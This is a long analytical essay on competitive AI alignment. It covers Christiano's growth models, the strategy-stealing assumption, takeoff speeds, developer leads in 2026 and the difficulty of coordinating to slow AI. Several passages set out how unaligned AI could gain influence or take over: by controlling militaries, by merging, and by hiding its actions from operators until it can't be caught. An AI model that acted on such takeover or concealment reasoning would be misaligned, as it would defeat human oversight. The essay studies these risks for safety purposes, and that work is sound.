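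A developer could solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense and still be overtaken. Carlsmith listed cases in which the solution comes too late: an unaligned AI might already be at large, the careful developer might hold too small a share of the world's power, or the method might be too slow to use in an ongoing race. Full competitiveness would solve the problem of speed, but it would not remove an unaligned AI already at large or give the careful developer a larger initial share of power.

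Adequate competitiveness is closer to what people need, but researchers can't establish it from the method alone. A method that doubles the cost of a system may be adequate if one cautious developer is years ahead of everyone else, but far too expensive if ten developers are level and two are careless. Researchers working years in advance have to guess which situation will arise, and Christiano's stricter standard was meant to avoid that guess.

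## How a cost gap turns into lost influence

An unsafe company that earns a little more than its safe rivals and reinvests its profits will widen its lead every year. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* applies this to the whole economy. If resources invested unsafely grow faster than resources invested safely, people who invest safely will control a shrinking share of the world, even if they start with nearly everything and never become poorer.

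### The growth model

In Christiano's model, owners choose between safe systems and more efficient unsafe ones that divert part of their output. Both kinds reinvest, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano compared this to an employer who can get more efficient work by giving an employee a larger share of the gains, or by adopting aims closer to the employee's. He offered the comparison as an aid to intuition and warned against taking it too seriously.

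The owner of an unsafe system may still end up better off, as in the earlier example of a system that diverts half of its output. The people who stayed with safe systems lose influence instead.

How fast they lose influence depends on the efficiency gap. Christiano wrote that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would raise proportional influence 30-fold to 1,000-fold per decade. The lower figure compares the advantage with average economic growth, and the higher figure compares it with the returns on other investments. He did not show his calculation, but the following reconstruction comes close to both numbers.

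Assume that the economy grows by 3.5 percent a year, that investments return 7 percent, and that a tenfold advantage in productivity multiplies either rate by ten. Under continuous compounding, resources that grow at a rate *r* for *t* years multiply by e^(*rt*). Over a decade:

- At 35 percent a year, unsafe resources multiply by e^3.5, or about 33.
- At 70 percent a year, they multiply by e^7, or about 1,100.

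Compounding once a year would give only about 20 and 200, so Christiano probably used the continuous formula.

These factors overstate the change in proportional influence because safe resources also grow over the decade, by a factor of about 1.4 in the slower case and 2 in the faster one. Relative to safe resources, unsafe resources grow by a factor of about 23 or 545. If they start at 0.1 percent of the total, they reach about 2 percent in the slower case and 35 percent in the faster one. If unsafe resources are only 10 percent more productive, they gain 4 to 7 percent on safe resources in a decade, and a share of 0.1 percent stays at about 0.1 percent.

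The same assumptions give the time that unsafe resources need to grow from 0.1 percent of the total to half.

| Productivity advantage of unsafe systems | Years from 0.1 percent to half |
|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 to 2 |
| Tenfold | 11 to 22 |
| Twofold | 100 to 200 |
| 10 percent | 1,000 to 2,000 |

### Which gaps a society could handle

These numbers fit Christiano's judgement that society could probably handle a 10 percent cost gap but not a tenfold one. Governments would have centuries to respond to a 10 percent gap, but only a decade or two to respond to a tenfold gap. For much of that shorter period, the unsafe share would be too small to alarm anybody.

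The table also shows why he thought research is most valuable in the middle of the range. Suppose safe systems are 1 percent as efficient as unsafe ones. Raising this to 10 percent gains ten or twenty years, which may still be too little time to reach an international agreement against something so profitable. Going from 10 percent to about 90 percent gains a thousand years or more. Closing the remaining gap adds little, because a society that can't organise itself in a thousand years probably won't do so in two thousand.

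This reasoning depends on what a society can do with the time. Christiano considered three kinds of response:

- AI researchers could favour safe systems when they develop and distribute their work. He expected some of this to happen informally, because engineers tend to prefer projects that they think help people. Unsafe projects would then find it slightly harder to hire, and safe systems would improve slightly faster. He thought this would cover small gaps and was unsure about large ones.
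- States could restrict unsafe AI or confiscate the resources it controls. He would have been surprised if they managed to block systems many times more efficient than the safe ones, and pointed to the record on nuclear disarmament.
- One cautious project could stay so far ahead of its rivals that it could afford an inefficient but safe system. He doubted that this was feasible or desirable, though a very sudden advance in AI would make it more plausible.

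All the figures assume today's rates of growth, which AI may raise. Christiano told Filan that the cost of getting the same work from an AI system halves in roughly a year. While AI does little of the world's work, this falling cost hardly affects total output. Once AI systems can replace human workers, doubling the number of systems will come closer to doubling total output.

If the whole economy doubled every year, unsafe systems with a tenfold advantage would go from a 0.1 percent share to half in about 13 months. With a 10 percent advantage, they would take about a hundred years. That would still give a legislature a long time to act, but much less time than the same gap would give it in today's economy.

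### When the gap is zero

If safe and unsafe systems are equally productive, their resources grow at the same rate and their shares of the total stay constant. But the growth model includes only what each side earns by investing. An unaligned AI might also gain influence by lobbying, persuading, threatening or fighting, and an equal return on investment doesn't guarantee that people can match it in those activities.

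*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) names the extra premise this requires. Whatever an unaligned AI can do to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources must be able to do something equivalent and gain about as much influence. The influence must also be flexible, meaning people can decide later how to use it, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" here means copying, a usage from game theory, where one player can sometimes use the other's winning strategy.

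The assumption is plausible for many strategies. If an unaligned AI makes money by designing better medicines, a competitive aligned AI can design medicines too and pay the profits to its owners. The only difference is how the money is eventually used.

The assumption has a mathematical basis in a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. The players in her games divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose an unaligned coalition controls one player out of a hundred and people control the other 99. Each of the 99 can choose its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the unaligned player. All hundred players then have the same expected share, so people together can expect 99 percent of the total.

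The 99 players don't need to coordinate for this to work. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that all 99 had to share would be hard to keep secret.

A minority has no similar protection. Taylor constructed a game in which every player picks a number, and only those who picked the most popular one share the prize. A majority can agree on a random number and take nearly everything. The theorem can therefore reassure people only while aligned systems hold most of the resources.

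Even a majority may get less than its proportional share. A commenter pointed out that some coalitions with just under two-thirds of the players can't secure more than half of the total. A coalition with exactly two-thirds of the players can guarantee itself two-thirds of the total, because it can split into two groups that each match the opposing third.

Taylor thought copying a strategy outside a game was the harder problem. If an unaligned AI buys the land next to its factory, nobody else can make the same purchase. People would have to copy the way the AI turned its circumstances into a plan, and apply it to their own. She left open how to do that.

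Wei Dai questioned whether "assumption" was the right word. He thought researchers should treat it as a goal and ask how hard it would be to achieve, because if it were too hard, they might do better to seek an agreement among governments. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for other arguments, such as one that a particular alignment method would lead to an acceptable outcome. He agreed that the goal of making the premise true deserved its own name.

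### How copying can fail

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. Developers can train an AI towards profit more easily than towards a good future for humanity, because they can measure profit. Institutions such as companies also pursue profit more easily, because they must reward their managers for something measurable. Simple goals also make it easier for a large group to work together.

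Other failures arise because people are vulnerable. An AI with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, doesn't have to work out what to do with its resources. People who want to decide later how to use theirs have to stay alive until then and avoid being manipulated into wanting something else. They may have to spend heavily on defences against weapons and propaganda, and an AI can do without those defences.

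Threats are difficult to copy too. Suppose an unaligned AI threatens a mutually ruinous war unless people give up a tenth of what they own. People who would never start such a war can't credibly make the same threat. Taylor's theorem excludes this case by assuming a fixed total, so no player can gain by threatening to destroy part of it. Finally, some people refuse to lie or kill whatever the result, so their AI systems couldn't use strategies that depend on either.

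Research on competitive alignment mainly addresses the difficulty of training AI towards goals that are hard to check. It does less about threats and nothing about people who choose unaligned systems anyway. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said he was particularly worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai saw a deeper conflict in Christiano's approach. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means that people stay informed about what a system does and can correct it or shut it down. But people make mistakes, and Dai argued that a system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. For example, if people fail to understand a complicated strategy, they can't approve copying it.

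Christiano replied that owners wouldn't have to approve each step. An owner could ask the system to make money and ensure that the owner stays in control of it, or to acquire influence that the owner can use later. Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano assumed narrow instructions when arguing that his systems were safe, and broad ones when arguing that they were competitive.

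Christiano replied that the narrow instructions applied only to single training steps, in which a system never has to exceed its overseer. The finished system would learn from an even more capable overseer, itself an AI, which would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are worth having. If that training works, the system can follow a strategy that its owner would not have understood. The owner must then trust the training, because they cannot check the strategy directly.

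### Coalitions that a careful system cannot join

Copying may also fail if unaligned systems can combine in ways that aligned ones can't. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares cooperation between two AI systems with cooperation between two companies. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. They can instead merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, which could create a third system to pursue a combination of their goals.

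*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that an aligned AI is not fully competitive unless it can merge as well. A corrigible system seems unable to merge with one that isn't. If its owner could still shut down or alter the merged system, the other party would have little reason to agree, and if the owner couldn't, the merger would end the owner's control.

Aligned systems that wait for people to work out whether a merger is safe may also be delayed for years, while unaligned systems merge without them. Dai gave the example of three parties that each hold a third of the universe, where any one can hold off another but two together can destroy the third. If people's systems are the slow ones, they are likely to be the party that is destroyed. This game does not satisfy the conditions of Taylor's theorem, because people don't have the same moves available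 as the other parties.

Christiano thought simple arrangements would probably capture most of the gains from merging. Two equally powerful parties could build an agent whose only task is to secure control of the future, and later flip a coin to decide which of them receives it. They would not have to agree in advance on how to combine their goals, and people could take as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. He thought researchers could treat this kind of bargaining mostly separately from alignment.

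Dai replied that the coin flip suits some parties much better than others. Somebody who values every additional galaxy as much as the last would be equally happy with a 50% chance of everything or a guaranteed half. Somebody who mainly wants enough for a good life would much prefer the guaranteed half, and most people are probably closer to this second type. Christiano doubted that the guaranteed half would be available, because a party that likes gambling can keep making risky investments until it either loses everything or becomes strong enough to win a war.

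The coin flip would preserve humanity's expected share of the future, which is what the strategy-stealing assumption concerns, but it would also leave an even chance that people end up with nothing. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs an aligned AI that can negotiate better terms, and neither Dai nor Christiano described how it would do that.

### Returns to scale and reinvestment

In the growth model, every dollar earns the same return, however much its owner has. In practice, larger investors might do worse because the best opportunities run out. A tenfold advantage in making one product stops producing tenfold growth once everybody has bought it. Christiano told Filan that bottlenecks would keep output from doubling each time the number of AI systems doubles, but he didn't think they would prevent very large effects within years. If bottlenecks slow the unsafe side, everyone else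 would have more time than the table shows.

The opposite is also possible. In another post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai noted that many industries favour large firms, yet firms stop growing at some point. Dai attributed this to the cost of getting many people with their own interests to work together. A company whose workers are all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all of that cost and could grow much larger.

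If larger owners grow faster, having a majority helps people only if they act as a single owner. Suppose people own 95 percent of the economy, divided evenly among a hundred companies, and a single unaligned system owns the rest. That system is about five times as large as each company and would outgrow them all, even though aligned and unaligned systems of the same size are equally efficient.

People could respond by combining too. Copies of a corrigible AI that all serve one person can work together without merging their goals, which removes part of the coalition problem but greatly concentrates power. Dai expected that some countries might put their whole economies under one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused.

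A separate difficulty is that an AI that cares only about the distant future can reinvest all its income, while people also spend theirs on housing, holidays and their children. Christiano suggested counting only the part of human preferences that concerns the long term. On this view, impatience causes a one-time loss of human influence, after which people who care about the distant future keep pace with the AI.

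The size of that loss depends on how much human wealth belongs to people who save for the distant future. For example, people might own 99 percent of everything and an unaligned AI 1 percent. If savers hold half of the human wealth, people still own about 98 percent of what remains after the rest of the human wealth has dwindled away. If savers hold only a hundredth, people end up with about half. Dai similarly objected that even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could cost humanity much of what the universe has to offer. He thought that people might wish, on reflection, that they had given the long term more weight.

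### Law and force

Governments could interrupt the growth of unsafe resources at any point, which the model does not include. With a tenfold cost gap, unsafe systems that start with 0.1 percent of resources take 6 to 13 years to reach 5 percent, and another 5 to 9 years to reach half. A government that noticed the problem at 5 percent would still command far more resources than the unsafe systems. But it would need to identify those systems and act against their owners while they were making a great deal of money.

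The economist Robin Hanson hoped that law could protect people even after AI had far surpassed them. He compared humanity to a pensioner who is choosing a country to retire in, has few skills to offer, and mostly needs neighbours who respect property. If AI systems used the same laws among themselves as with people, they would have reason to keep those laws intact. Dai replied that systems able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so people's property rights would depend on laws that only people needed.

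Unaligned AI systems could also seize influence by force. Christiano told Filan that, unless people are very careful, AI systems will run most of the militaries that matter. He imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of about human ability, in which people discover that the systems are working against them. By then the systems might control the means people would have used to replace them. A group of systems that commanded the armed forces but held only a small share of the economy could then take the rest at once, instead of gaining influence gradually as its wealth grew.

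Christiano thought violence was the less likely outcome, because he didn't expect people to resist very hard. By default, he pictured a rich person who gives orders to subordinates but finds that nothing ever comes of them, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible. This person still legally owns all their wealth, so a model that measured influence by legal ownership would show no loss.

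## The assumption of gradual progress and many developers

In the growth model, unsafe systems gain on safe ones over years or decades, which requires rival developers to keep competing for that long. If one project's AI went from unremarkable to vastly superhuman within a week, the project, or the system itself, could determine who controls the future before any rival had undercut it on price. It would matter enormously whether that system was aligned, but hardly at all whether alignment had made it less efficient than a rival's.

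The argument for competitive alignment assumes that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, lasts much longer than the most advanced developer's lead. A three-month lead would probably be decisive in a two-week takeoff, but only a modest advantage in a four-year one. But the speed of takeoff doesn't determine the number of developers. A government could merge its country's AI companies into one project during a gradual takeoff, and several companies could be equally advanced when a fast takeoff begins.

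### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In February 2018, Christiano argued that a continuous acceleration ("slow takeoff") was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff"). He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long past doublings took: 1,000 years for the first one after the year 0, 100 years for the one that ended in 1860, and 15 years for the fastest, which ended in 1975. Even a "slow" takeoff, with its four-year doubling, would be almost four times as fast as that. Christiano expected AI to change the world earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because weaker systems would have transformed the economy by the time anybody built AGI.

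His main argument was that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build a weaker AGI first, and it will have almost as large an impact. He thought this pattern had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano considered the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against him. If the last system before AGI were like a chimpanzee, nobody would have much use for it, and AGI would transform the world abruptly. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will make every system as useful as they can. He thought that an AI of chimpanzee level, built to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over the world of 2018, but that by the time it exists, other people will own systems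 that are only slightly weaker.

He answered several other arguments in the same way. An AGI might improve itself very quickly, but a weaker system would have been improving itself more slowly before that. Scaling up a model might make it much more powerful, but somebody would already have trained a smaller one. He suspected that he had missed or misunderstood the best arguments for a fast takeoff.

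In 2021, Yudkowsky rejected the essay's inference from gradual technical progress to gradual impact. He accepted that a powerful system nearly always has a slightly weaker precursor. For example, the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction almost sustained one an hour earlier. But he argued that a small technical difference can change what a system has reason to do. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators will behave well because it expects them to catch it otherwise, while one that can hide everything has no such reason to wait.

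Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep the weaker systems from changing the economy much. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so better AI would not get vaccines to people much sooner. He thought the economy would probably grow at its usual pace until AI suddenly killed everyone.

A smooth record of AI progress isn't enough to choose between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's accounts, because Yudkowsky also expected smooth trends up to the point where they break. Economic growth is better evidence. Once AI systems can do much of what people do, Christiano's account becomes more likely if they have already transformed the economy, and Yudkowsky's becomes more likely if growth has hardly changed.

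### How gradual "gradual" has to be

Christiano's definition can classify steady progress as a fast takeoff. A worked example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI starts that year producing as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to that level, which together with ordinary growth in human output more than doubled the total. The takeoff therefore only just counts as slow.

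If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first year in which total output doubled would begin with AI producing about an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by only about a quarter in the preceding four years, so takeoff would count as fast even though AI output had grown at a constant rate throughout. A year before the doubling began, AI would have been producing little more than 1 percent as much as people, so few people would have seen the doubling coming in the economic statistics.

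Progress can also be continuous and still leave little time. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. Four years is long enough for rivals to matter, but much shorter than the centuries over which a society could respond to a 10 percent efficiency gap at today's growth rates.

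### What a fast takeoff changes

Christiano considered the opposite case in a postscript to *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He imagined AI going from something nobody cares about to radically superhuman in days or weeks, while the rest of the world carried on at its usual speed. The first developer might then take over the world before anyone else caught up.

He called this "an easy social solution", because a single careful developer could make an agreement among many unnecessary. If alignment made that developer's AI ten times less efficient, the AI might need ten weeks to take over instead of one. The delay would matter only if a rival were close behind. But the solution is easy only for the developer, because everyone else would have to live with its decisions.

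The example can be put in general terms. Suppose that a careless project needs a time *T* to take over, and that an aligned system with efficiency *e* needs *T*/*e*. The careful project finishes first if its lead is longer than *T*(1/*e* − 1). For a *T* of one week, it needs the following lead:

- less than a day at 90 percent efficiency
- nine weeks at 10 percent
- almost two years at 1 percent
- about 1,900 years at 0.001 percent

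Research that raises efficiency from 0.001 to 10 percent would turn a hopeless plan into one that might work. Raising it further to 90 percent would save only about two months. Christiano therefore wrote that people who expect a fast takeoff should care more about reaching 10 percent, since that may be all they need. He added that these people are probably working on somewhat different safety problems and more pessimistic overall.

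### Building the minimum system

MIRI's researchers had a plan suited to a fast takeoff. One participant in an online discussion of their disagreement with Christiano described it as building the minimum AI system "capable of stabilizing the overall strategic situation". The developer would then "buy a whole lot of time" to work out what to do with the future.

To stabilise the situation, the system would have to stop other people from building dangerous AI, or at least make such AI harmless. It wouldn't need to run companies, do every kind of science or fully understand human values. Another participant wrote that Yudkowsky had become more optimistic about a first AGI that carries out limited tasks than about one that works out what humanity would want on reflection. The participant believed Soares had too.

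The plan has advantages. A system with a few narrow abilities is probably easier to align than one that has to match its rivals at everything, and its developers can leave out any dangerous ability that the task doesn't require. They have to succeed only once, whereas a competitive method has to keep working as AI improves. The plan also doesn't depend on the strategy-stealing assumption, because there would be no unaligned AI left to compete with. And it requires no treaty, although the developer would be imposing on other countries terms they might well have refused to accept.

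Dai said that Christiano was only trying to match unaligned AI, while MIRI was trying to beat it. He added that some at MIRI, such as Soares, might have chosen the harder goal because they were pessimistic about what would happen if aligned AI merely kept up, not because they expected to win. According to AI Impacts' summary of Christiano's view, MIRI counted it as success if nobody ever created an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built it.

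The speed of takeoff affects how capable the minimum system has to be. In a fast takeoff, the system faces today's defences. In a gradual one, rivals already have AI that is nearly as good, and they can use it to protect their computers, armed forces and laboratories. A system that can stop every rival has to be far ahead of their AI at hacking, persuasion or weapons, the abilities a cautious developer would most like to leave out. Rival states would also have time to notice the project and sabotage it.

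Someone who expects a gradual takeoff could still prefer the minimum-system plan if they thought that nobody could align a system as capable as the most careless developer's. They would then need either a very large lead or an agreement to hold rivals back. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might still want competitive alignment if they expected several developers to be days apart when it starts, since any developer that took ten weeks instead of one would fall behind.

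### How close the developers were in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had taken the lead in turn, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

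These figures make the lead look less secure than it was, because Epoch counted models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days with the two models. Epoch also counted any model with a higher score as a new leader, even if the increase was within the margin of error.

In the scores Epoch published with this analysis, the best models of nine companies, five American and four Chinese, were within about 12 points of each other. OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, a tie given the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, 12 points correspond to about ten months of progress.

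Many more people can use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best of these trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The lag was six months when an open model had to outscore the closed one rather than roughly match it. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and companies don't always release their best closed models. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

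By early September 2026 the lead had changed again. Artificial Analysis (2026), which uses a different set of tests, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Meta was the third-ranked company.

The earlier formula shows how much efficiency a careful leader could give up with leads like these. The leader finishes before a careless rival if its system's efficiency is at least *T*/(*T* + *L*), where *L* is its lead. This assumes that the lead stays the same and that lower efficiency slows a project proportionally.

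| Lead over a careless rival | Takeoff of one week | Takeoff of one year | Takeoff of four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median lead of a top model) | 13% | 88% | 97% |
| 4 months (lag of open models) | 5% | 75% | 92% |
| 50 weeks (GPT-4's lead) | 2% | 51% | 81% |

In a one-week takeoff, a leader with a typical lead could use a system close to Christiano's figure of 10 percent efficiency. In a four-year takeoff, the same leader would need 97 percent efficiency to stay ahead until the end. That is more than the 90 percent that Christiano thought a competitive society could accept, so a leader that expects a gradual takeoff gains little by trying to win outright. Even a lead as long as GPT-4's would not be enough to offset a tenfold loss of efficiency.

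The assumption that there are many developers fitted the released models of 2026 well. It could stop being true if governments merged companies, if the cost of computing power drove most developers out, or if one developer's small lead began to grow by itself.

### Whether a small lead could grow

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS analysis of whether states can deter each other from building superintelligence, describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once one group's AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Each improvement would speed up the next, until the leader was strong enough to interfere with its rivals' projects. The analysis also notes that China is unlikely to lose its power if Chinese AI always remains nearly as good as American AI.

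A developer's lead in capability can grow even if its lead in months stays the same. Suppose that AI capability, measured by how much research a system can do, first takes six months to double, and that each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. A developer two months ahead starts with an advantage of about 26 percent. After its rival's fifth doubling, the next takes about two months, so the leader's system is twice as capable as the rival's. After the rival's tenth doubling, the leader's system is about 20 times as capable. If each doubling instead took 20 percent longer than the last, the leader's advantage would shrink.

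The rival can also narrow the gap by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its model. The leader may run short of computing power for experiments, however many AI researchers it has. Christiano's reply about self-improvement also applies here. Systems that automate a tenth or a half of the research will come first, and several developers will probably have them.

If AI research had already begun to accelerate itself strongly, the best scores should have been rising faster and faster. Epoch found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before they answer. Its published scores then rose at nearly the same pace, about 16 points a year, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so they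 show no runaway acceleration up to that point. But they cover only released models, and a company whose systems had begun to speed up its own research would probably see the effect internally first.

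## Why prosaic alignment researchers doubted that AI could be slowed, 2016–2018

When several developers are only months apart, none of them can slow down for long without losing its place unless the others slow down too. Christiano and the people who argued with him therefore treated slowing AI mainly as a problem of reaching agreement. They usually discussed whether people would refrain from using unsafe systems that work better than the safe ones, which is a narrower question than whether AI research could pause. Banning a finished system is different from slowing research, but both measures fail if enough people profit from ignoring them.

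Nearly all the written reasons for doubt come from Christiano, who gave most of them in a few sentences while arguing for something else.

### Laws at home and rivals abroad

In February 2017 Christiano considered two kinds of regulation. A government could require developers to invest adequately in alignment, or it could restrict the kinds of AI they deploy. He called enforcing such rules within one country "already a huge headache" and did not elaborate.

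Christiano may have had two difficulties in mind. A regulator can't require adequate investment without knowing how much is adequate, and in 2017 nobody knew what it would take to align a very capable system. Restricting deployment would also require telling dangerous systems from harmless ones that use the same methods and run on the same computers. Neither difficulty makes regulation hopeless, since governments regulate medicines without fully understanding how they work. But they can learn from failures of medicines because society survives them, and he was worried about AI failures that society might not survive.

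He thought the international problem was worse. A country that holds back its AI industry risks letting a less careful country overtake it, and only an effective agreement between them would remove that risk.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the careful country gives up. At today's growth rates, a government could tolerate a 10 percent disadvantage for a long time while it negotiated, but not a tenfold one.

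### What a defector gains

Christiano also argued that the reward for breaking an agreement grows with the power of the forbidden systems. To see how this affects enforcement, suppose an owner earns 1 by keeping to the agreement and *g* by secretly using an unsafe system. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and confiscate all the cheat's earnings. Cheating then earns *g*(1 − *q*) on average, so an owner who cares only about average earnings will cheat unless *q* is at least 1 − 1/*g*.

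| Productivity advantage of the unsafe system | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9% |
| Twofold | 50% |
| Tenfold | 90% |
| Hundredfold | 99% |

The calculation leaves out the owner's fear of a catastrophe, and prison sentences would lower all the figures. Still, it fits Christiano's view that if unsafe systems are only slightly more efficient, rules against them would only have to make unsafe projects a little harder. If their advantage grows as AI improves, catching the same share of cheats may no longer be enough a few years later.

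Deterrence also has to work on nearly everyone if a few defectors can outgrow the rest. If twenty developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the agreement, the chance that all twenty keep it is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

Penalties might not deter people who would welcome unaligned AI for its own sake, since they may accept a high risk of losing their money. The authorities would have to keep powerful computers away from them. Christiano did not estimate how many such people there are or say whether they could get enough computing power to matter.

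Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had raised similar worries in *Racing to the precipice*. They modelled several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can speed up by skimping on safety, and worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of precaution. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The first team to finish wins everything in this model, whereas Christiano's defectors win by growing faster over a longer period. In both cases, another reckless developer makes things worse for everyone.

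### The nuclear comparison

*Technical and social approaches to AI safety* mentions nuclear disarmament as a discouraging example of international coordination. Governments have known for decades that nuclear war would be a disaster, but several still keep large arsenals, partly because each fears giving up its weapons while a rival keeps some.

Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries have gone better than disarmament. They are also closer to slowing AI in one respect, because disarmament requires states to give up something they already have, and in 2016 nobody had the AI systems that worried Christiano. But AI is harder to restrain in another respect because, unlike a bomb, a system that produces cheaper goods earns its owner money.

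One reader of Christiano's November 2016 essay on destructive technology thought that keeping everybody from building dangerous AI would be basically impossible without AI that did "incredibly intrusive work all over the place". Christiano disagreed. He imagined a world like ours in which a single agency has exclusive access to all post-1950 technology, much as a modern state claims a monopoly on violence. The agency would control the powerful computers, the factories that make their chips, and the advanced manufacturing and chemical industries that supply those factories.

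Anyone who wanted to build AI in secret would first have to rebuild these industries. Christiano thought this would take groups of hundreds of people, and the police already watch criminal groups of that size. He preferred this arrangement to one in which everyone has a powerful computer and the authorities monitor how people use it. The year 1950 was only an analogy for some future date after which an agency might control any new technology. He also doubted that the agency could remain stable without significant progress on controlling AI.

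Several readers were appalled. One preferred destruction by AI to such a loss of liberty. Another asked how anybody could remove the agency from power, and pointed out that restrictions on nuclear technology had not stopped North Korea. Christiano replied that he had described a world people can imagine but had not recommended it, and that a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship. He agreed that nuclear controls had stopped most countries but not all.

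Stopping most countries from building a dangerous technology may be good enough for nuclear weapons but not for AI. North Korea's bombs make it dangerous to attack, but they don't make its economy grow faster than everyone else's. A country whose unsafe AI was ten times as productive as the safe kind could start small and outgrow the others unless they intervened early. If the advantage were only 10 percent, a nuclear-style agreement with a few holdouts might work well enough.

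### Whether anyone could check

Christiano's sketch of the agency also shows that he did not consider a ban on dangerous AI unenforceable in principle. His doubts were about incentives. He explained why companies and states would want to break an agreement, but he did not argue that violations would be impossible to detect.

A government's fear of falling behind depends partly on whether it can tell if its rivals have stopped developing AI. If it can see that a rival has stopped, it can stop too, and start again as soon as the rival does. If it can't, it may carry on just in case, even if both would prefer to stop. Anyone who uses Christiano's reasons to argue that no agreement could work therefore also has to argue that governments couldn't verify that others had stopped.

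He also relied on judgement for other steps, including how large an efficiency gap society could cope with, and he made the nuclear comparison in half a sentence. His claims about incentives are better supported because they follow from the size of the gap and from ordinary self-interest.

### What would persuade AI researchers

In his essay on prosaic AI, Christiano doubted that AI researchers would restrain themselves, even without a treaty, unless they had very strong evidence that nobody could align such systems. He thought they would probably need such evidence before making a serious move towards a different kind of AI, or even starting to talk seriously about the coordination that hard-to-align AI would require.

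Christiano hoped that alignment research might supply this evidence. In the comments on Jessica Taylor's account of his disagreement with MIRI, he described how researchers would pick a programme that might lead to powerful AI, such as training better network designs on ever larger computers. They would then look for a general method of turning whatever the programme produces into an aligned system of about the same ability. If they could show that no such method exists, he expected to be able to convince people that the programme needed careful handling.

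Wei Dai doubted this. He argued that any such result would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs, and that the people who most needed convincing would assume some other design could be both aligned and competitive. He added that two programmes might each have a recipe while a system that combined their results had none. Christiano thought it would be enough if people agreed that one particular programme was dangerous, because they could then switch to a safer one, or carry on and accept that they needed other protection.

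Christiano was more hopeful elsewhere in the same discussion. When a commenter argued for working directly on the coordination problem before AGI took off, he called this a good project that he would "really like to see more people working on", and apologised in case he had seemed dismissive in the past. He had recently spent a little time thinking about it and had found plenty of promising work to do. He also believed that a sufficiently persuasive, charismatic or accomplished person could probably already get AI researchers to agree to restrict access to AI if it proved dangerous.

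This is hard to reconcile fully with his view that researchers would need strong evidence first. A conditional promise doesn't restrict researchers when they sign it, so they would probably need less evidence to sign one than to accept an immediate restriction. But they would have to keep the promise just when the systems had become valuable, and they would first have to agree that the danger was real. At that point, they might want the same strong evidence.

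Christiano recognised that a successful agreement of this kind would weaken part of his own case. His two reasons for valuing alignment research were that convincing evidence of the problem's difficulty would help AI researchers coordinate, and that the research had a reasonable chance of succeeding even if coordination failed.

### Why Christiano chose technical work anyway

Christiano chose to work on alignment research, but he told Dai that he could imagine it being less promising than work on improving society's ability to coordinate. He suspected that alignment research was more effective, but said the comparison mattered little for his own plans because of comparative advantage. A theoretical computer scientist can reasonably work on algorithms even if diplomacy matters more, if others are better at diplomacy. Without that consideration, Christiano said, he would have thought more about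 how promising the other work was.

His comparative advantage does not show what a government, or someone with different skills, should do, and his choice of career is not evidence that coordination would fail.

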